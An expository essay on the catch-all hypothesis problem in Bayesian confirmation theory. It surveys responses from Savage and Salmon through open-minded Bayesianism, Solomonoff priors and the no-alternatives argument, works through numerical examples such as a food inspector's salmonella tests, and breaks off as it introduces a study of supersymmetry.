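# The catch-all hypothesis problem in Bayesian confirmation

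## What the catch-all hypothesis is and why its likelihood is hard to state

Bayesian confirmation theory, a part of philosophy of science, uses probability to describe how evidence supports or undermines a hypothesis. Its main tool is Bayes's theorem, which assigns a probability to a hypothesis by weighing it against its rivals. The theorem works only if the listed hypotheses cover every possibility, and scientists can rarely list them all. Bayesians who take this problem seriously add a catch-all hypothesis, the hypothesis that none of the others is true. To apply the theorem, they then need one number for how probable the catch-all is and another, which is harder to justify, for how probable it makes the evidence.

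### The theorem and its last term

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Someone 80% confident of rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, most Bayesians accept two core rules about credences. First, if exactly one of several possibilities must hold, a person's credences in them should add up to 1. Second, when a person gets new evidence, they should set their credence in every possibility it excludes to 0, then scale up the others by a common factor until they add up to 1 again.

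A hypothesis's prior is its probability before a person takes a given piece of evidence into account, and its posterior is its probability afterwards. Its likelihood is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. (This often causes confusion, because in ordinary English "likelihood" means probability.) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* illustrates the terms with a blood test for HIV. The test is positive for 99% of infected people and 5% of uninfected people, so the two likelihoods of a positive result are 0.99 and 0.05. For a patient from a group in which one person in ten carries the virus, the prior is 0.1, and a positive result raises it to a posterior of 0.69. If only one person in a thousand carries the virus, the posterior after a positive result is 0.02.

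That calculation covers every possibility, because a patient either has the virus or does not. "Not infected" only denies a hypothesis, as the catch-all does, but its likelihood is easy to estimate because a laboratory can test many uninfected people and count the positives. Nobody can estimate the likelihood of "neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's" this way.

Suppose, then, that scientists have k − 1 explicit hypotheses, meaning hypotheses that someone has stated and that say how probable the evidence would be if they were true. Call the catch-all H<sub>k</sub> and the evidence E. For any hypothesis H<sub>i</sub> on the list, Bayes's theorem reads:

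$$P(H_i \mid E) = \frac{P(H_i)\,P(E \mid H_i)}{P(H_1)\,P(E \mid H_1) + \dots + P(H_{k-1})\,P(E \mid H_{k-1}) + P(H_k)\,P(E \mid H_k)}$$

The numerator is the prior of H<sub>i</sub> times its likelihood. The denominator is the total probability of the evidence, which is the sum of every hypothesis's prior times its likelihood. This sum is the same for every hypothesis being assessed, and its last term is the catch-all's. So nobody can compute the posterior of any hypothesis on the list, however precise, without values for the catch-all's prior and likelihood.

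The priors of all the hypotheses, including the catch-all, must add up to 1, so assigning priors to the explicit hypotheses also fixes the catch-all's prior. Their likelihoods need not add up to any particular total. If the evidence has a probability of 0.9 under one explicit hypothesis and 0.3 under another, nothing follows about its probability under the catch-all.

### "Something else"

Statisticians debated the matter in London in July 1959. Leonard Savage lectured at Birkbeck College to win support for subjective probability, which treats a probability as a person's opinion, measured by the odds that the person would offer. *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (Savage, Bartlett and colleagues, 1962) contains the lecture and the discussion that followed.

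The challenge came from George Barnard, a British statistician who preferred to compare hypotheses by their likelihoods alone. He said that probabilities add up to 1 only if the list of hypotheses is complete, and that it never is, because someone with more imagination or information can always propose an explanation that nobody had thought of. Savage replied that one can always complete the list by adding "something else". He thought the probability of this hypothesis was poorly defined but usually "definitely very small". He also granted that the probability of an observation given this hypothesis would be particularly vague, which he called "an unpleasant reality".

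Savage's example was the melting point of californium, a radioactive metal. A list of possible temperatures is complete only if californium has a melting point, and it might instead turn straight from solid to gas, or soften gradually as glass does. Savage answered that Bayes' theorem still gives a probability for each melting point *given that there is one*, and this calculation needs neither the catch-all's prior nor its likelihood.

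Barnard objected by asking for the probability that a penny comes up heads given "something else," and answered, "We do not know." A hypothesis is useful in Bayes' theorem only if it lets you compute probabilities for the data, and "something else" does not let you do this.

Dennis Lindley, another British statistician, thought the objection was a distraction. In the discussion recorded in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference*, he took a posterior to give only the probabilities among the hypotheses suggested so far. If someone produced a brilliant new hypothesis tomorrow, he said, we would add it. Maurice Bartlett objected that the new hypothesis's prior would then change from zero to something else overnight. Lindley replied that the prior was ε, not zero, and that the stated hypotheses shared the remaining 1 − ε. Barnard answered that "choice of letter has an emotional significance."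 Mathematicians habitually use ε for very small quantities, but he pointed out that nothing in the argument made this one small.

Barnard's better point was about comparing probabilities calculated from different lists of hypotheses. Suppose he tests a penny against one list of alternatives and gets a probability of one third that it is unbiased, then tests a second penny against a different list and again gets one third. Barnard asked whether he would have any reason to treat the two pennies alike. Lindley answered that all probabilities are conditional and that he would bet at 2 to 1 in either case. Barnard replied that this would be justified only if you knew that each list included the true hypothesis, which you do not. You can already use likelihoods to bet on one stated hypothesis against another. Probability was supposed to add the odds on a hypothesis against "the rest of the universe",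 but you can't get those odds from a probability that holds only within the list.

Both men seem to be right about something. Lindley's conditional probabilities are perfectly meaningful, and for choosing among melting points they may be all that anyone wants. But the step from them to an unconditional probability runs through the catch-all:

$$P(H_i \mid E) = P(H_i \mid E,\ \text{the list contains the truth}) \times P(\text{the list contains the truth} \mid E)$$

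The second factor is at most 1, so the conditional probability is an upper bound on the unconditional one. A later version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* points out that if the evidence drives a hypothesis's probability close to 0 within the list, its unconditional probability is also close to 0. If the evidence drives it close to 1 within the list, the hypothesis may still be improbable, because a theory that nobody has considered may do better. A high probability from a calculation like Lindley's is therefore not enough on its own to establish a hypothesis.

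### Why the number is worse than vague

Savage called the catch-all's likelihood vague. The philosopher Wesley Salmon went further in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science or Tom Kuhn Meets Tom Bayes* (1990), arguing that it is utterly intractable.

Salmon's shorter paper of the same year, *The Appraisal of Theories*, illustrates the problem with the astronomy of Galileo's time. Galileo saw Venus go through a full set of phases. The probability of that observation is clear on two of the theories: 1 on Copernicus's and 0 on Ptolemy's. The failure of astronomers to see the stars shift position over the year is a harder case, because Copernicus's theory could accommodate it only if the stars were extremely far away, which few people at the time found plausible. Tycho Brahe's system, in which the sun circles a motionless Earth and the other planets circle the sun, gives both observations a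 probability of 1. But these three systems are not the only possible ones, so the list needs a fourth entry, "none of the above", and it is unclear how probable the phases of Venus are on that hypothesis.

Salmon argues that the catch-all is equivalent to a disjunction (an "or" statement) of every hypothesis outside the list, including those nobody has invented yet, rather than a single hypothesis. The likelihood of a disjunction of rival hypotheses is the average of its members' likelihoods, weighted in proportion to their priors. Calculating it requires knowing the members, how probable each makes the evidence, and how plausible each is relative to the others. Some of the unknown members will entail the evidence and so have a likelihood of 1, but the average also depends on the other members and on the weights. If half the catch-all's weight is on theories that entail the evidence and half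 on theories that exclude it, the likelihood is 0.5, but different weights could give almost any other value. Salmon concludes that fixing the number would require guessing the future history of science.

Salmon gives an example from optics. In the 1830s David Brewster, a British physicist who favoured the particle theory of light, challenged wave theorists with a phenomenon he had discovered: a gas can block light of one very precise colour and let through light of an almost indistinguishable colour. Wave theorists could not explain this, and neither could Brewster. The catch-all here is the hypothesis that light is neither a classical wave nor a stream of Newtonian particles. To say with any confidence how probable the dark lines in the spectrum were on that hypothesis, Brewster would have needed the atomic physics of the following century. Salmon avoids the problem by comparing stated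 theories only with one another, using the ratio of their posteriors, in which the catch-all's likelihood cancels out.

A committed subjectivist can object here. Savage said near the end of the London exchange that a person may well have probabilities given "something else", and that they mean what any other probabilities mean, though they are likely to be "particularly intuitive as opposed to reasoned". Anyone can name such odds, but nobody else has a reason to adopt them, whereas scientists with different priors normally agree on the likelihoods of explicit hypotheses. The 2021 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry marks this difference in its notation. It puts a subscript on probabilities that may vary from person to person, including the likelihood of the catch-all, but not on the likelihoods of concrete hypotheses.

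This difficulty still leads some modelers to leave out the catch-all. In *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) assessed the evidence for consciousness in chatbots, chickens and humans by averaging over 13 perspectives on what consciousness is. Averaging this way treats the 13 as a complete list, though they acknowledge that it is incomplete. They considered reserving some credence for an unknown theory but decided against it because they knew neither what prior to give it nor what it would predict about the systems under study. In a footnote, they suggest that one might generate the unknown theory at random each time the model runs.

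### What a small prior can do

A simple example from the philosophical literature shows that the catch-all's likelihood can greatly change the result even when its prior is tiny. The difficulty of stating that likelihood therefore matters even if, as Savage also remarked, "something else" is usually very improbable.

A food safety inspector wants to know whether a restaurant takes the required precautions against salmonella. She assumes that a clean kitchen contaminates 1% of its dishes and a careless one 20%, and that her test strips are always accurate. She orders five dishes, and all five test positive. The likelihood of this result is 0.01<sup>5</sup>, or one in ten billion, if the kitchen is clean, and 0.2<sup>5</sup>, or 0.00032, if it is careless. If she gives these two hypotheses equal priors and considers no others, she should be almost certain that the kitchen is careless.

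The original example puts no figure on the catch-all. Suppose that she gives it a prior of 0.01 and splits the rest equally, 0.495 to each explicit hypothesis. Her posteriors then depend on a number that she does not have:

| Probability of five positives given the catch-all | Posterior of the catch-all | Posterior of "careless" | Posterior of "clean" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.016 | 0.000000005 |
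| 1/32 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.0000001 |
| 0.0001 | 0.006 | 0.994 | 0.0000003 |

In the middle row, the catch-all gives each dish an even chance of testing positive. "Careless" remains 3.2 million times as probable as "clean" in every row, because the catch-all affects both posteriors only through their shared denominator, which cancels in their ratio. But the conclusion about the kitchen changes from near certainty that it is careless to near certainty that something else is going on, such as faulty strips. Shrinking the catch-all's prior doesn't help much, since even with a prior of one in a thousand, a catch-all with a likelihood of 1 has a posterior of 0.86.

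This happens because both explicit hypotheses made the result very improbable. The catch-all's prior of 0.01 is small compared with 1, but in Bayes' theorem the product of that prior and the catch-all's likelihood is compared with 0.495 times 0.00032, which is far smaller.

Fitelson and Thomason (2008), in *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore even very implausible theories*, show that the point is general. Their target is the assumption that, when the known theories have priors adding up to nearly 1, one may leave the rest out. They imagine an urn of 10<sup>15</sup> balls and 26 theories about its contents. Theory A, with a prior of about one half, holds that every ball but one bears the letter A and that the odd one bears a Z. Theory B has half that prior and says the same of the letter B, and so on down the alphabet to Theory Z, on which all the balls bear a Z. Its prior is about 1.5 in 100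 million. Someone draws a ball, and it is a Z. Leave out the last three theories, whose priors together come to about one in ten million, and Theory A stays at one half as if nothing had happened. Keep them in, and it falls to about 3 in 100 million. (The paper prints a figure ten times as large, a slip that makes no difference to the argument.)

The omission misleads people because it looks harmless by one measure. Fitelson and Thomason prove that dropping theories with a tiny combined prior can only slightly change the probability of the evidence given that Theory A is false, if the change is measured by subtraction. In the urn example, this probability falls from 3 in 100 million to one in 10<sup>15</sup>. But the posterior depends on the ratio, and the first number is 30 million times the second.

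They conclude that ignoring improbable or unknown theories is safe only if it is certain that no unknown theory makes the evidence very probable, or if at least one of the known theories in the calculation makes it reasonably probable. They suspect that neither condition often held in the history of science. The first amounts to knowing that the catch-all's likelihood is low, which Salmon says nobody can know. The second is easier to check, since it concerns only theories that someone has written down. The inspector's evidence fell far short of meeting it. If exactly one of her five dishes had tested positive, the condition would have been met, because the careless hypothesis gives that result a probability of 0.41. The probability of her catch-all could then not have risen above about 0.04, whatever its likelihood.

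## Theoretical responses to the problem

A Bayesian who finds the catch-all's likelihood hard to state can look for a way to reason without it, or argue that it is available after all. Most of the literature takes the first approach.

### Comparing only explicit theories

Salmon, who called the number intractable, proposed doing without it. Write out Bayes's theorem for two explicit hypotheses, H<sub>1</sub> and H<sub>2</sub>, and divide one version by the other. The shared denominator cancels, and the catch-all's prior and likelihood go with it:

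$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid E)}{P(H_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)}$$

A scientist who starts out thinking H<sub>1</sub> ten times as plausible as H<sub>2</sub> should switch to H<sub>2</sub> only if the evidence is more than ten times as probable on H<sub>2</sub> as on H<sub>1</sub>. If both hypotheses entail the evidence, it should not change anyone's preference between them.

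Likelihoods can be a problem for explicit theories too. Nineteenth-century physicists thought that a wave needed a medium, so on the wave theory of light alone, the probability of sunlight crossing empty space was zero. Wave theorists responded by proposing that an invisible ether filled space. Salmon treats this as replacing the theory with a longer one, "waves plus ether". The longer theory has a much higher likelihood, and anyone who finds the ether far-fetched can give the longer theory a lower prior.

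Salmon thought comparing theories was enough for science. He agreed with the historian of science Thomas Kuhn that scientists choose between available theories and never judge one in isolation. But comparison alone doesn't give any theory a probability of its own. A ratio of 1,000 to one between two theories' posteriors is compatible with values of 0.9 and 0.0009, and also with values of one in a million and one in a billion.

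Salmon himself seems to want more than the ratio can provide. Discussing the dark lines that neither Brewster nor the wave theorists could explain, he remarks that, with hindsight, the catch-all "was looking very strong at this point". This is a sensible judgment when every available theory is in trouble, but a ratio between the wave theory and the particle theory cannot express it. Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics and critic of Bayesian accounts of evidence, similarly objects to purely comparative verdicts because one theory can do better than another even when neither has passed a serious test.

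### Reserving a share for the unknown

The physicist and philosopher Abner Shimony gave the catch-all its name. In a 1970 essay, "Scientific Inference", he defended "tempered personalism", which treats probabilities as personal opinions, as Savage did, but constrains them. In *Vindication*, a later reply to a critic, he restated the main constraint, which is that a seriously proposed hypothesis should have a prior high enough to give it a chance of acceptance by the end of the investigation.

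As Salmon summarises the view, the success of science is a reason not to give serious hypotheses priors close to zero, but its difficulty is a reason to keep those priors fairly low, which leaves a fairly high prior for the catch-all. Shimony declined to put a number on that prior. *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (de Canson 2024) quotes his explanation that each investigation sets up a "'local' universe of discourse" in which the probability axioms hold. Within it, scientists calculate as if their list of hypotheses were complete, so they again get Lindley's conditional probability. The prior reserved for the catch-all is a good reason to be modest about the result, but it isn't used in the calculation.

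In *Bayes or Bust?* (1992), the philosopher of science John Earman discussed a way to use the probability reserved for the catch-all. When someone states a new theory, the Bayesian takes its probability from the catch-all and leaves every other theory's probability unchanged. If the catch-all had 0.2, the new theory might get 0.05, leaving 0.15 for a catch-all that no longer includes it.

*A-ha, I hadn't thought of that* (Romanovskiy, 2022) examines at length two doubts Earman had about this. One is that later theories get ever smaller shares. If each new theory takes half of what is left of the 0.2, the tenth starts with about 0.0002. Earman feared that such a late theory would have "not much of a fighting chance".

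This doubt is less damaging than it looks, because strong evidence can make up for a low prior. Evidence can also restore probability to the catch-all, as the food inspector's five positive tests could, leaving more probability to assign to the next theory.

Earman also doubts that shaving off can account for scientific revolutions. Because shaving off takes a new theory's probability entirely from the catch-all, it never lowers the probability of an older theory. Yet Einstein's special theory of relativity made physicists less confident in the rival theories of Hendrik Lorentz and Max Abraham, which assumed classical space and time.

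### Leaving the catch-all's values open

Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn proposed an "open-minded Bayesianism" in 2016 that Romanovskiy prefers to other uses of the catch-all, because it never requires anyone to invent numbers for it. It has two versions. In the "vocal" version, the catch-all's prior is a letter, τ, its likelihood is another, x, and both stay blank. The explicit hypotheses share the remaining 1 − τ. For the food inspector, who gave a clean and a careless kitchen equal priors and then got five positive tests out of five, this gives:

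$$P(\text{careless} \mid E) = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}(1-\tau)(0.2^5)}{\tfrac{1}{2}(1-\tau)(0.2^5 + 0.01^5) + \tau x}$$

She cannot evaluate this, though the ratio of "careless" to "clean" is still 3.2 million to one. Formally, the blanks make her belief state an imprecise probability, a set containing one probability function for each way of filling in the blanks. The set is very wide because it includes every row of the earlier table.

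The "silent" version drops the letters that stand for the catch-all's unknown probabilities and makes every probability conditional on the true hypothesis being on the current list. This is Lindley's position plus a rule for adding hypotheses to the list. Wenmackers and Romeijn recommend using the silent version for routine work and the vocal version when a new hypothesis comes up.

Suppose the inspector now thinks of a new hypothesis, that her test strips are contaminated and always come out positive. If so, the probability of five positives is 1. She gives the hypothesis the prior she thinks it should have had, taken from the catch-all's share, and then applies the old evidence. If all three explicit hypotheses have equal priors, contamination is now 1/0.2<sup>5</sup>, or 3,125, times as probable as carelessness. Among the hypotheses on her list, the probability of "careless" drops from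 0.9999997 to about 0.0003, though she has not tested another dish. Even if she had thought contamination a thousand times less plausible than carelessness, it would now be about three times as probable.

This example also shows why it can be wise to leave x blank. Suppose she had already given the catch-all a prior of 0.01 and a likelihood of 1/32, as in one row of the earlier table. The product of the two is about 0.0003. Contaminated strips were part of that catch-all, so the product of their own prior and likelihood cannot exceed this figure. Because their likelihood is 1, their prior could be at most about 0.0003, a limit set by a guess she made before she had thought of contamination.

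Romanovskiy argues that the proposal answers both of Earman's doubts, because a new theory can overtake the old ones, as the contaminated-strips hypothesis did, and adding theories doesn't visibly use up a reserve of probability. The second reason is weaker, since Wenmackers and Romeijn accept that the worry about shrinking shares of probability returns once someone gives τ a value.

A more serious problem concerns convergence. If an ordinary Bayesian's list includes the true hypothesis, with a prior above zero, her predictions will almost certainly approach those of the true hypothesis as data accumulate. Sterkenburg and de Heide prove in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* that Wenmackers and Romeijn's proposal does not preserve this guarantee.

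A fair coin illustrates the danger of choosing priors after seeing the data. After 20 tosses, someone suggests that the coin was bound to produce exactly those 20 results and will land heads from now on. The record has a probability of 1 on this hypothesis and about one in a million on the hypothesis that the coin is fair. If the two hypotheses get comparable priors, the new one's posterior probability will be close to 1. It will soon fail, but someone can then tailor another hypothesis to the longer record, so the predictions may never settle at one half. Sterkenburg and de Heide offer a "forward-looking" version of open-minded Bayesianism that keeps a form of the guarantee.

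Other critics attack reverse Bayesianism, the rule that a new hypothesis leaves the ratios among the credences in the old ones unchanged. De Canson lists several of them, including Anna Mahtani, who imagines a visitor to a flat where Bob, a tenant, lives with his landlord. The visitor hears someone singing in the shower and wonders whether it is Bob or the landlord. As far as she knows, "a tenant is singing" is true exactly when "Bob is singing" is true, so she gives them the same credence. Then it occurs to her that there may be a second tenant. If her credence in "the landlord is singing" must keep its old ratio to her credence in each of the other two claims, those two credences must stay equal, so she must give no credence to the second tenant being the singer.

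Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson give a different counterexample. A man sees his partner slip into his best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working, and concludes that they are having an affair rather than just being good friends. Someone then points out that the two may be planning his surprise birthday party. He had not thought of this, and it should raise his confidence in "good friends" relative to "affair", even though he had already considered both.

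The birthday party changes the ratio because it changes a likelihood. A secret visit had seemed very improbable if the two were only friends, and now it does not. The inspector's hypotheses are less vulnerable to such changes because each fixes the probability of a positive test in advance. The rule therefore looks reasonable for well-specified statistical hypotheses and doubtful for looser ones. Romanovskiy also concludes that the rule has exceptions, but would keep it as part of a more general procedure for revising credences.

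### Starting with every computable hypothesis

Awareness growth, which means coming to consider a possibility that one had not considered before, would cause no trouble for someone who had every possibility on the list from the start. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, defend a scheme of this kind that Ray Solomonoff, an early researcher in artificial intelligence, published in 1964. The list contains every hypothesis that a computer program can express, and each has the prior

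$$P(H) = 2^{-K(H)}$$

Here K(H) is the hypothesis's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it on a chosen reference computer. A 10-bit hypothesis has a prior of about one in a thousand, and a 20-bit hypothesis has a prior of about one in a million. The priors add up to no more than 1.

Under this scheme, a theory has a prior even before anyone thinks of it. Once someone proposes the theory, one updates that prior on the old evidence in the usual way, and Rathmanner and Hutter conclude that the problem of new hypotheses is "formally solved". The scheme also deals with theories tailored to the data. A program that outputs the record of 20 random coin tosses typically needs at least 20 bits, which lowers its prior by a factor of about a million and cancels what it gains by fitting the record perfectly. Finally, the scheme restores convergence, because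 the total error of its predictions has an upper limit proportional to the complexity of the true hypothesis.

In principle, this gives the catch-all a definite likelihood, because the definition fixes both the theories and the weights in Salmon's average. But nobody can calculate that average, because it involves an infinite sum that a program can approach from below without ever establishing how close it has come. Anyone who uses the scheme therefore has to work with a small part of the list. A hypothesis has the same prior whichever others one includes, so Rathmanner and Hutter do not think this matters. But its posterior still depends on the hypotheses left out, so every practical approximation has its own catch-all.

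The priors also depend on the reference computer. For any string of data, however complex, one can design a computer that produces it from a one-bit program. Rathmanner and Hutter regard such machines as contrived and assume a "natural" reference computer without built-in biases. They suggest that any natural machine can run another's programs using a short interpreter, but concede that "natural" has no rigorous definition and that there is no agreed standard machine. The interpreter's length limits how much the priors from two machines can differ. If the interpreter takes 100 bits, their priors for the same hypothesis can differ by a factor of up to 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. A long enough stream of data will outweigh any fixed factor, but a sample as small as five plates of food may not.

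A hypothesis that no program can express gets a prior of zero, so the list of hypotheses is complete only if the world is computable. Rathmanner and Hutter think it is, on the grounds that every known physical system is computable.

### Giving the catch-all an ordinary credence

De Canson denies that the catch-all needs special treatment. Someone who has a credence of 0.7 in "it is a novel or a book of poems" should have a credence of 0.3 in "it is neither", whether or not she expects to learn of other genres. If she later hears of short stories, she divides "neither" into "short stories" and "something else", just as she might divide "poems" into verse and prose poems. Maher had already argued in *Probabilities for new theories* (1995) that Bayesian theory can assign probabilities to theories that nobody has yet thought of.

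De Canson disputes the inference from "we do not know what the catch-all contains" to "we cannot say how probable it is". In her main example, someone receives a wrapped book from a friend. The recipient knows of novels and poetry collections but has never heard of short stories. She also knows that her friend loves experimental literature, which gives her good reason to think the book is neither a novel nor a book of poems. She can therefore be confident in the catch-all without being able to name any genre in it. If her friend has never mentioned novels or poems, she may even find it easier to judge how probable the catch-all is than to judge which of those two is more likely.

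De Canson adds that explicit hypotheses can be just as opaque as the catch-all. A layperson told that the candidates in fundamental physics are supersymmetry and quantum gravity understands neither any better than "something else". But Romanovskiy had noted that some specialist understands an established physical theory and can work out what it predicts, whereas nobody can do this for a theory that does not exist yet. De Canson's argument that difficulty comes in degrees is stronger. If Bayesians had to give up every proposition whose relation to the evidence was unclear, they would have to give up most of what they study.

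The book example justifies a prior, but whether it also justifies a likelihood depends on the evidence. When the parcel is surprisingly light, for example, a recipient who has received many odd books from the friend over the years can recall what fraction of them were light and use that as the likelihood, even though she cannot say what kind of book this one is. "Not infected" in the HIV test works the same way, because in both cases people have already observed instances of the catch-all.

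Fundamental physics offers no such instances. De Canson's other example is a physicist who expects current theories to turn out to be false because so many earlier ones did. That record is a reason to give the catch-all a high prior, but the physicist cannot infer from it how probable a particular result at the Large Hadron Collider would be if the Standard Model, the current theory of elementary particles, were false.

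De Canson tends to conflate the probability of the catch-all with the likelihood on it. When she quotes Salmon's phrase "the utter intractability of the likelihood on the catchall", she replaces "likelihood on" with "probability of". She mentions elsewhere that Salmon was concerned with the likelihood, but both of her counterexamples are about how confident to be in the catch-all itself.

One could set the catch-all's likelihood by convention at the average of the explicit hypotheses' likelihoods. The philosopher Michael Strevens raised this idea and quickly dismissed it, and Romanovskiy discusses it. For the inspector, that average is 0.00016. Because her two explicit hypotheses have equal priors, the total probability of the evidence is also 0.00016, and Bayes's theorem leaves the catch-all's probability unchanged. So five positive tests out of five would not make her any more suspicious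 that she had overlooked something.

She could also work backwards. If she feels after the five positives that there is an even chance that something else is going on, and her prior for the catch-all was 0.01, she has implicitly given it a likelihood of about 0.016. This number is definite, but she has derived it from the conclusion it was supposed to help her reach.

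## What history and experiments show about unlisted possibilities

One could try to base the catch-all's probabilities on experience. The history of science includes cases in which nobody had listed the true theory, and psychologists have measured how much probability people give to "everything else". Most of this evidence bears on the catch-all's prior rather than its likelihood.

### When the truth was not on the list

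In 1831 David Brewster, who studied dark lines in light that neither theory of light could explain, reported on the state of optics to the British Association for the Advancement of Science. As Salmon recounts, he freely admitted that the wave theory had explained and predicted more than any rival, but he still thought it false. He found the ether implausible and noted that sound, which also travels in waves, shows nothing like the dark lines.

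Physicists later abandoned the ether. They also found that the dark lines depend on the structure of atoms, a problem that helped to overturn classical physics around 1900. So Brewster was right to doubt the wave theory, but he would have done better to raise his credence in "neither" than to stay with the particle theory. We can assign a likelihood in this case only in hindsight, and only for the one unlisted theory that physicists eventually accepted.

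It is also a selected case. Salmon mentions another difficulty for the wave theory, polarisation, which it could not explain while physicists thought light waves vibrated along their direction of travel, as sound waves do. Early in the nineteenth century, physicists resolved the difficulty by proposing that light waves vibrate sideways. Anyone who had taken polarisation as a sign that the truth lay outside the list would have been wrong, or at least premature. A collection of famous revolutions leaves out anomalies that were resolved within an existing theory, so it cannot show how often the catch-all is true.

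Kyle Stanford has made the best-known attempt to draw a general conclusion from the historical record. Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation*, reconstructs his argument in three steps. Past scientists typically failed to conceive of alternatives to their favourite successful theories. Present scientists are therefore probably failing too. So we should not believe today's best theories insofar as scientists reached them by eliminating the rivals they could think of. An older argument, the pessimistic induction, starts from the claim that most successful past theories turned out to be false. Magnus sees an advantage in Stanford's generalising about scientists instead of theories, because there is a fact about how many scientists were working between 1800 and 1850 but perhaps none about how many theories they considered.

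Stanford accepts elimination as a method of inference. If one of five people in a secluded manor committed a murder and the evidence clears four, the fifth did it. He worries about using elimination to choose theories about remote subjects, such as the constitution of matter, the distant past of the Earth and the far reaches of the universe. There, he thinks, we are much more likely to miss an unconceived alternative (a theory that would fit the present evidence but that nobody has yet thought of) than we are to miss a sixth person in the manor.

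Magnus accepts the argument in this limited form but rejects it as a case against science in general. He points out that physicists in 1785 had observed only objects moving far more slowly than light, so special relativity would have fitted their data as well as Newton's mechanics did. But he denies that the data supported the two theories equally, because by the standards of 1785 relativity would have been a sceptical fantasy, like the idea that we live in a computer simulation. Stanford counts an alternative as serious if some actual scientific community eventually accepts it. Magnus replies that we would accept the simulation hypothesis too if we one day woke up outside the simulation, and that this possibility is no reason to take it seriously now.

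In Bayesian terms, Newton's mechanics and relativity had the same likelihood in 1785, and Magnus argues that relativity deserved a tiny prior. That seems right, and it is a reason to favor Newton's mechanics over relativity alone. It is a weaker reason to favor Newton's mechanics over the catch-all, because the catch-all's prior is the sum of the priors of all the unlisted theories, which can be substantial even if each theory is too far-fetched to take seriously by itself.

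One can also use the historical record without generalising from it. In *Extending the Argument from Unconceived Alternatives*, Rowbottom points out that a theory's posterior could fall considerably if somebody thought of a serious rival that predicted the evidence equally well. Since past scientists overlooked serious rivals, Rowbottom asks anyone who believes that well-confirmed theories are approximately true why they are confident that this would not happen again. This shifts the burden of proof but doesn't give a numerical probability for the catch-all.

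Rowbottom also describes how the likelihoods themselves can be unstable. In one imagined case, archaeologists in 1850 find what they take to be pictures of ducks in the temples and graves of an ancient Iberian people, and infer that the people held ducks sacred. Rabbits died out in antiquity in this story, and nobody has heard of them. Then someone digs up a preserved rabbit, and it becomes obvious that the pictures could equally well show rabbits. Before the discovery, no one could have asked how probable such pictures were if the people revered rabbits, and even the description "pictures of ducks" assumed that the pictures showed ducks. Explicit theories have a similar problem, since scientists may not know what their own theory predicts until someone devises a workable model. One of Rowbottom's examples is Laplace's equations for the tides, which mathematicians spent well over a century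 trying to solve, even for seas of idealised shape.

### What a failed search for rivals is worth

Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) prove in *The No Alternatives Argument* that, under fairly weak conditions, a theory gains support when scientists have looked hard for an alternative and found none. Some physicists reason this way about string theory, which they cannot test directly.

Let T be the claim that the theory is empirically adequate, meaning that it agrees with all past and future observations. Let Y be the number of rivals that satisfy the same theoretical constraints, fit the existing data and make different predictions about future experiments. Let F be the fact that nobody has found such a rival, and let D be the difficulty of finding one, which covers everything from the cleverness of the scientists to the computers available. The proof needs five assumptions:

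1. For someone who already knew the value of Y, learning F would make no difference to the probability of T.
2. D is independent of Y.
3. More rivals never make a failed search more probable, and greater difficulty never makes it less probable.
4. More rivals never make T more probable.
5. For at least two values of Y with non-zero probability, the larger value makes T strictly less probable and, at some level of difficulty, makes a failed search strictly less probable.

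It follows that

$$P(T \mid F) > P(T)$$

A second theorem extends the result to people who think there may be infinitely many rivals, as long as they are not certain of it. Dawid and colleagues make a finite number more plausible by counting rivals coarsely. Two versions of a theory that differ only in the value of a parameter count as one, and so do two interpretations of quantum mechanics that make the same predictions.

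The theorem's assumptions imply that a search for rivals is more likely to fail when there are fewer of them, but leave open how much more likely. This makes the assumptions easy to accept, but it also means that a failed search may raise the theory's probability by an arbitrarily small amount. Suppose a physicist thinks that the rivals are equally likely to be few or many and that the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. She gives the theory a probability of 0.5 if rivals are few and 0.1 if they are many. If rivals are few, she expects a search to fail with probability 0.6 on an easy problem and 0.9 on a hard one. If they are many, she expects it to fail with probability 0.1 on an easy problem and 0.8 on a hard one. A failed search then raises the theory's probability only from 0.30 to 0.35, while raising the probability that the problem is hard from 0.50 to 0.71.

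Dawid and colleagues recognise this alternative explanation for a failed search and concede that it may gain more support than the theory. They also concede that the result depends on prior beliefs about the number of rival theories, on which scientists may reasonably differ. If the physicist had begun only 5% confident that the theory had few rivals, the same failed search would have raised the theory's probability from 0.12 to 0.13.

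They suggest basing these beliefs on the track record of a research programme. If similar theories have repeatedly made successful predictions, there were probably few alternatives to them, and there may be few to the latest one. In particle physics, for example, physicists argued from the 1980s that only some form of the Higgs mechanism, which gives particles their mass, could account for the data, and experimenters at the Large Hadron Collider later found the Higgs boson. String theory shares some of this background, although it is hard to say how similar two theories must be for one's success to count for the other.

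Stanford's historical cases, however, suggest that a failed search for rivals is weak evidence for a theory. If past scientists usually missed rivals that existed, a failed search is nearly as probable when there are many rivals as when there are few. In the physicist's example, suppose the probability of missing every one of many rivals on an easy problem is 0.5 instead of 0.1. The failed search then raises the theory's probability only from 0.30 to 0.31.

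### Assigning numbers to unknown explanations

Richard Dawid and the physicist James Wells have since assigned explicit numbers to unknown theories in a study of supersymmetry, the hypothesis that every known type of particle has a partner with a different spin. Many physicists expected the LHC to find some of these partners, but so far it has found none. In *A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry*, Dawid and Wells (2024) calculate how confident a physicist could reasonably have been in supersymmetry before the LHC ran, and how confident one could be now.

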